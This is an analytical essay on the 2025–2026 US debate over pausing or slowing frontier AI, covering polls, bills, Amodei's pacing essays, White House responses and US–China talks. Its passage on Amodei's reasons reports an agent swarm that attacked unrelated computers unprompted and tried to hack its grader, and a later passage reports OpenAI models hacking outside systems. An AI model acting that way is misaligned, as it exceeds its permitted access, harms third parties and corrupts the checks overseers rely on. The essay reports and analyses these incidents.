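Others became more supportive of restraint. In Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, the venture investor Albert Wenger explained why he and his wife had signed after holding off on earlier appeals for a pause. *AI 2027* had only described a slowdown, but in July 2026 the non-profit behind it, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

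### Bills in Congress

The bill in Congress that came closest to halting AI development in 2025 was Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. It would have fined developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without taking part in the federal testing programme, but it would not have stopped them from training one.

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres. On 3 September 2026 he went further than the October statement, announcing legislation for a permanent, unconditional ban on superintelligence and renewing his demand for a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had signed the October statement almost a year earlier, but it called only for a conditional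 prohibition.

Support also came from the right. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, urged him in a letter to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Approval would be a form of licensing, which Altman had recommended to senators in 2023 but not in 2025. The prevailing view in the White House was still that America would win the race by keeping regulation light.

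### What Americans told pollsters

The institute released its statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Thirty per cent said that "superhuman AI" should never be developed, and another 34 per cent said that developers should build it only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. Five per cent supported unregulated development.

Tegmark claimed on this basis that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll does not support that. The 95 per cent who did not back unregulated development included people who wanted ordinary regulation and people who had no opinion. The choice was also easy, since the poll mentioned no disadvantage to waiting and few people will say that a dangerous technology should arrive before anyone knows it is safe.

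Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, three months after the DeepSeek shock, the polling company Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded to help America compete with China. The survey made them choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development was slower, and developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In October 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

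| Poll | Choice or judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, spring 2025 | Safety rules or speed | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether and when to build superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once it is safe |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

None of these questions mentions China. Some people may want slower development only if China slows down too, so a question that raised the possibility that China would not slow down would probably get less support. But for support for safety rules in the Gallup poll to fall from 80 per cent to below half, more than three in eight supporters would have to change their minds. The sponsor's interest in competition with China also makes it unlikely that the wording favoured caution.

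The Gallup result shows support for rules, which does not imply support for a pause or a prohibition. The institute's poll did ask about a prohibition, but an organisation campaigning for one paid for the poll. Together, the two polls make it unlikely that public opinion narrowed the debate. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast.

### Why calls to pause had less room in 2025

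By 2025 the companies had moved away from binding limits, and officials treated the word "pause" as a sign of extremism. The administration's argument about China could explain this, but four other explanations fit at least part of the evidence.

*Pause For Thought*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, described a 2023 debate in which people who all thought AI was dangerous disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. In that debate, *AI pause will likely backfire* warned that enforcing a lasting ban could increase the risk of permanent tyranny. One commenter replied that nobody could yet monitor even a temporary pause. The same year, *We're Not Ready* backed "responsible scaling policies", under which a company promises stronger safeguards or a halt when its models reach set levels of danger. Its author worked for Open Philanthropy and was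 married to Anthropic's president.

Verification was still a weakness. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander imagined a supporter who keeps proposing an enforceable agreement with China and an opponent who keeps replying that America cannot pause alone. Some readers called this a caricature and gave better objections. One suspected that many supporters would want America to pause even if China refused. Some campaigners do think an American pause alone would be better than none.

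Another reader pointed out that a pause in training would not stop China from building chip factories. The simple formula for a mutual pause, in which r is zero and the American lead stays the same, leaves this out. Suppose the United States has ten times China's computing power, which is Alexander's estimate as summarised in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. If America's stock of chips doubled during a mutual pause while China's quadrupled, the advantage would be down to five times (10 × 2 ÷ 4) when training resumed. An agreement could cover chips as well, but it would be harder to negotiate.

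Disappointment with the models of 2025 probably also mattered. Sacks had exploited it after GPT-5 appeared in August. A few days before the October statement, mathematicians ridiculed an OpenAI researcher for saying that ChatGPT had solved open problems, when it had only found existing solutions online. The issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that reported the statement also announced a test in which the best AI agent could automate only 2.5 per cent of a set of real freelance projects. A ban on superintelligence seemed less urgent when AI could not do most office work. That reason no longer held by late 2026, when AI systems were solving open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

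The DeepSeek shock came between Altman's two hearings and made his warning about a narrow lead more believable. But OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 five months before R1 appeared, so the shock can only have strengthened the company's existing position. It also cannot explain the public's views, since Gallup found strong support for safety rules soon afterwards.

Company lobbying explains more. Public Citizen, a consumer group, calculated that the industry put hundreds of millions of dollars behind Trump and his party in 2024 and 2025, according to SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*. Donations do not prove influence, but there is a more direct case. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (May 2026) attributes Trump's retreat from the order to tech billionaires, while Trump himself cited America's lead over China. Companies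 also use the China argument when they lobby, as OpenAI did in its letter about the action plan, so the two explanations overlap.

This overlap makes it difficult to measure the administration's influence. Altman and OpenAI were warning about authoritarian AI before Trump took office, and Sacks and Krishnan came to government from venture capital. Officials may have persuaded companies, but companies had at least as much opportunity to persuade officials. The clearest signs of the administration's influence are in how people addressed it. Lehane quoted Vance's speech, and the institute courted Trump's supporters and promised not to slow AI in general. This suggests that people adapted their words to those in power, but not that they changed their minds.

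Calls for restraint grew during 2026 while officials were still using the argument. Bannon's group asked for compulsory approval, and Sanders proposed a ban. This is further evidence that the argument was not the main thing holding such demands back. More capable models are a better explanation for the growth. The argument seems to have had more effect on what the government was willing to put into law. Trump's June order kept testing voluntary and ruled out licensing.

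Officials still intervened at times. Transformer reported in *Government control of AI has begun* that the White House had asked Anthropic to hold back a model, although it had no specific legal power to block one and had published no thresholds for doing so. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Altman's 2023 proposal would at least have given developers written standards and an agency to apply them.

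## The September 2026 call for a slowdown

Throughout 2025 the administration could describe calls for restraint as the work of a few donors and one troublesome company. That became much harder on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down and the heads of several rival companies, which Trump expected to win the race against China, agreed with him.

### The employees' statement

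Amodei had been moving towards this for months. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in a 38-page essay in January he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for its exaggerated language, but thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been then. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

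On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signers later rose to 1,386. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then move too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work.

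The signers wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement had no six-month term and no limit on model size.

Who signed the call mattered more than what it requested. Besides Amodei, the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In 2025, Sacks had blamed fear of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few rich donors. That does not explain the fear among people who earn their living by building AI.

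Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The White House therefore knew more than six weeks before Amodei's essay that the biggest companies were thinking about a slowdown.

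The employees who signed the call wrote that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They described a situation much like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Vance had raised the same problem with Douthat by asking whether China would pause too. He offered it as a reason for doubt about pausing, whereas the employees saw it as a reason to find a way out.

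A slowdown looks easier to coordinate among companies than among countries, because Congress could bind every American laboratory at once but no authority can bind both the American and Chinese governments. Sutskever added a comment to his signature saying that the idea would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down now. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He attributed this mainly to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and wrote that this process was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic.

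Amodei's other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. A swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked computers unrelated to its task without being asked to. It also tried to hack the "grader" scoring its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The incident is good evidence that such systems can pursue goals their makers never set, but the six to 12 months is his own forecast.

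His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
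- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because nobody in 2023 could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models offered many lessons about what goes wrong, and that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

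This changes how an AI catastrophe weighs against a Chinese lead. Amodei was arguing that a delay would have done almost nothing to lower the chance of catastrophe in 2023, but that this was no longer true. A person could therefore have rejected the 2023 letter, as he did, and still support slowing down in 2026.

### The condition about China

Amodei wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead, and export controls were very important to his plan. He restated this condition in November, writing that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

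The earlier formula for the American lead, L − rT, assumed that American laboratories stopped completely. Suppose instead that they carry on at s times their normal speed for T months, while Chinese laboratories work at r times theirs. The remaining lead is

L − (r − s)T

and the slowdown has delayed American progress by (1 − s)T months. Take a lead of nine months and American laboratories working at half speed, so that s = 0.5:

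- If Chinese laboratories keep to their normal speed (r = 1), the lead lasts 9 ÷ 0.5 = 18 months. The delay by then is 0.5 × 18 = 9 months.
- If a shortage of chips holds them to three-quarters speed (r = 0.75), the lead lasts 9 ÷ 0.25 = 36 months, and the delay is 0.5 × 36 = 18 months.

When r = 1, the Americans can never gain more time than the length of their lead, however gently they slow down. Amodei later estimated that the lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to 12 months, and even 12 months only just reaches the "year or two" he hoped for. His plan therefore needs either a deal with Beijing or controls tight enough to slow Chinese laboratories. Selling China more powerful chips raises r and shortens the time available.

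The formula treats both speeds as constant, which is doubtful if AI is speeding up its own development. Chinese laboratories would also have fewer new American models to learn from, which should lower r somewhat. Even so, the China objection remains a serious problem for any slowdown by democracies alone, and Amodei's first two steps involve only democracies.

### Support from rivals

Others in the industry said similar things in the week before the essay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned because he thought neither his company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

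Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then supported Amodei's call. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). None of the heads of the big American developers had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence eleven months earlier. Amodei asked for much less and asked it of everyone, so a chief executive could agree without promising to fall behind.

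Agreement of this kind commits a person to little. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and announced his own AI company four months later. Jensen Huang of Nvidia openly disagreed and dismissed the risks as overblown. He has a financial interest in opposing a slowdown, because Nvidia sells chips to all the companies that would be slowing down.

### Trump and Sacks reply

Trump told reporters during a trip to Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he telephoned Huang on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and told the audience that fears about AI were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Garekar collected these remarks.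 Vance also suspected that the companies' request was "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, said the call looked like regulatory capture, a charge he had also made against Anthropic in October 2025. His claim that regulation would protect the companies is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that it would ruin them.

The charge of regulatory capture was nonetheless stronger than it had been in 2025. Anthropic had been nearly alone then in supporting a modest law on publishing safety plans, but now most of the leading companies wanted limits, which is closer to what Stigler's theory predicts. By November Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block the release or even the training of a dangerous model, which could keep newcomers out. But a limit on the most capable models binds the leaders first and gives smaller competitors time to catch up.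 Companies that only wanted to protect their position would be more likely to ask for rules that hurt their rivals.

Sacks wrote on 13 September that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to be responsible, but he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He thought they were partly worried about lawsuits if their products caused a damaging cyberattack.

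Each company can slow down by itself, and fear of lawsuits would be a good reason to. But Amodei had asked for a joint slowdown and had warned that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging". American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so the companies might well need permission to slow down together. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the warning about China, because a voluntary American slowdown would help Chinese laboratories as much as a compulsory one of the same length. If Sacks could accept a voluntary slowdown, he was objecting to regulation, and the race with China does not explain that objection.

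On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI with global warming, which he also calls a hoax. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reported his claim that critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". After DeepSeek's release, opponents of regulation had argued that the lead was too small to risk. Trump was now citing a large lead as the reason against a slowdown, although by the formula above a larger lead is what would allow the United States to slow down.

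In August he had also suggested that China was backing the opposition to data centres in the United States. Ordinary local complaints explain that opposition fairly well. China would benefit if America built fewer data centres, and foreign accounts may have joined the argument online, but China's interest in the outcome is not evidence that it paid for or organised a campaign.

### What the government had already done

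Trump was refusing to regulate, but his administration had already held back American models. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called this a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", according to *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June was weaker because it let companies decide whether to give the government early access.

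Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because officials feared that people could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explained that officials used export control law because no AI safety law gave them the power. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October 2026, described the result as licensing in practice.

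The withdrawal lasted 19 days. It probably did little to reduce the lead over China, because Anthropic could keep training new models. But it did reduce sales, and Krishnan had told a conference in 2025 that market share would decide who won the race. Export controls had been the one kind of restriction meant to slow China and spare American developers, and in June officials used them against an American developer. They evidently thought that some dangers justified holding back a leading American model, regardless of what China did.

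On 29 September, the heads of the AI industry came to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

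The accord, which Trump had endorsed, included outside evaluators, Amodei's first step, but did not address the speed of development. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies could still define the scope of their own oversight. The same day, as Basu noted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report weakens the case for relying on each company to restrain itself.

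### The talks with Xi

Trump had raised AI with Xi before the companies' call. In May 2026 he said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Salvador (2026), writing for a pro-Trump think tank, welcomed the remark in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then pressed for a channel for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials shortly before the September summit.

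Trump said afterwards that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time talking about it". Late on 25 September, however, the White House published the results of the summit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and open a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel.

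The US-China dialogue did not require either side to limit anything. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each government would tell the other. Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Trump said he would "rather not integrate" with China because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

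Some people compared the channel with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The comparison supports both modest and hopeful expectations. The hotline did nothing to stop the two governments building nuclear weapons, but less than seven weeks after agreeing to it in June 1963, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The White House had set November as the deadline for the dialogue's next exchange. Trump was in China that month, and the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) lists super intelligence among the subjects of his live Fox News interview from Shenzhen on 18 November. At the end of the month Amodei applauded the White House for setting up the channel and encouraging further cooperation with China, though his own third step had called for more than a channel.

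### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and announced what Anthropic would do without one. The company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

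He was slowing down without anyone's permission, as Sacks had advised in September. The decision is also better evidence of his sincerity than any essay, because it put him at a disadvantage to his competitors.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thought this slightly too low. The effect was small because Anthropic was still doing research during those weeks, and research is much of what makes the next model better. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

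| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the waiting periods remain in place throughout the rapid progress. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of measure suggests that keeping new models out of AI research for a time interrupts the process Amodei feared, while delaying the start of pretraining mostly does not.

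The estimates also bear on the China objection. The estimated loss of two or three days is less than 2 per cent of a six-month lead, whereas the cruder formula with r = 1 would subtract the whole six weeks, about a quarter of the lead. An American company can evidently spend six weeks on security without giving China much ground. The loss is small because the measure does little to slow AI, and a slowdown long enough to satisfy Lifland would reduce the lead far more.

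### What remained of the 2025 argument

Officials had kept their main arguments. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), delivered in New Delhi in February, still praised Vance for turning the conversation in Paris "from safety to opportunity". Officials still described a race that one country would win, refused compulsory limits on the pace of development, and suspected the motives of companies that asked for such limits.

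The claim that the fears were baseless had lost most of its supporting evidence. In August 2025, Sacks could say that the leading models were improving steadily and that no take-off had happened. A year later, AI was speeding up the work of at least one leading laboratory, and agents had attacked computers without being told to. Trump flatly denied that the fears were justified and, unlike Sacks, offered no evidence.

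Faster progress also makes Vance's worry that the US could never regain a lost lead more reasonable, because automated research might widen the leader's advantage. The events of 2026 therefore strengthened both the case for slowing down and the case against doing it alone, which makes an agreement with China more valuable than it was in 2025. The administration had begun talking to Beijing about incidents, but Trump still treated the American lead as a reason not to cooperate further.

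Amodei himself raised the China objection to a pause in his November essay. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted more than he argued that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

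Lifland disagreed with Amodei about the pause. He thought that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international deal. He therefore thought the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thought the United States should resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

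The proposed pause directly answers the question Vance asked in Rome, because it would end if China did not join. If the Americans began with a six-month lead and Chinese laboratories kept working at full speed, two months of failed talks would leave the Americans four months ahead. But a president who had paused might find it hard to decide that talks had failed, and Beijing would gain from prolonging them.
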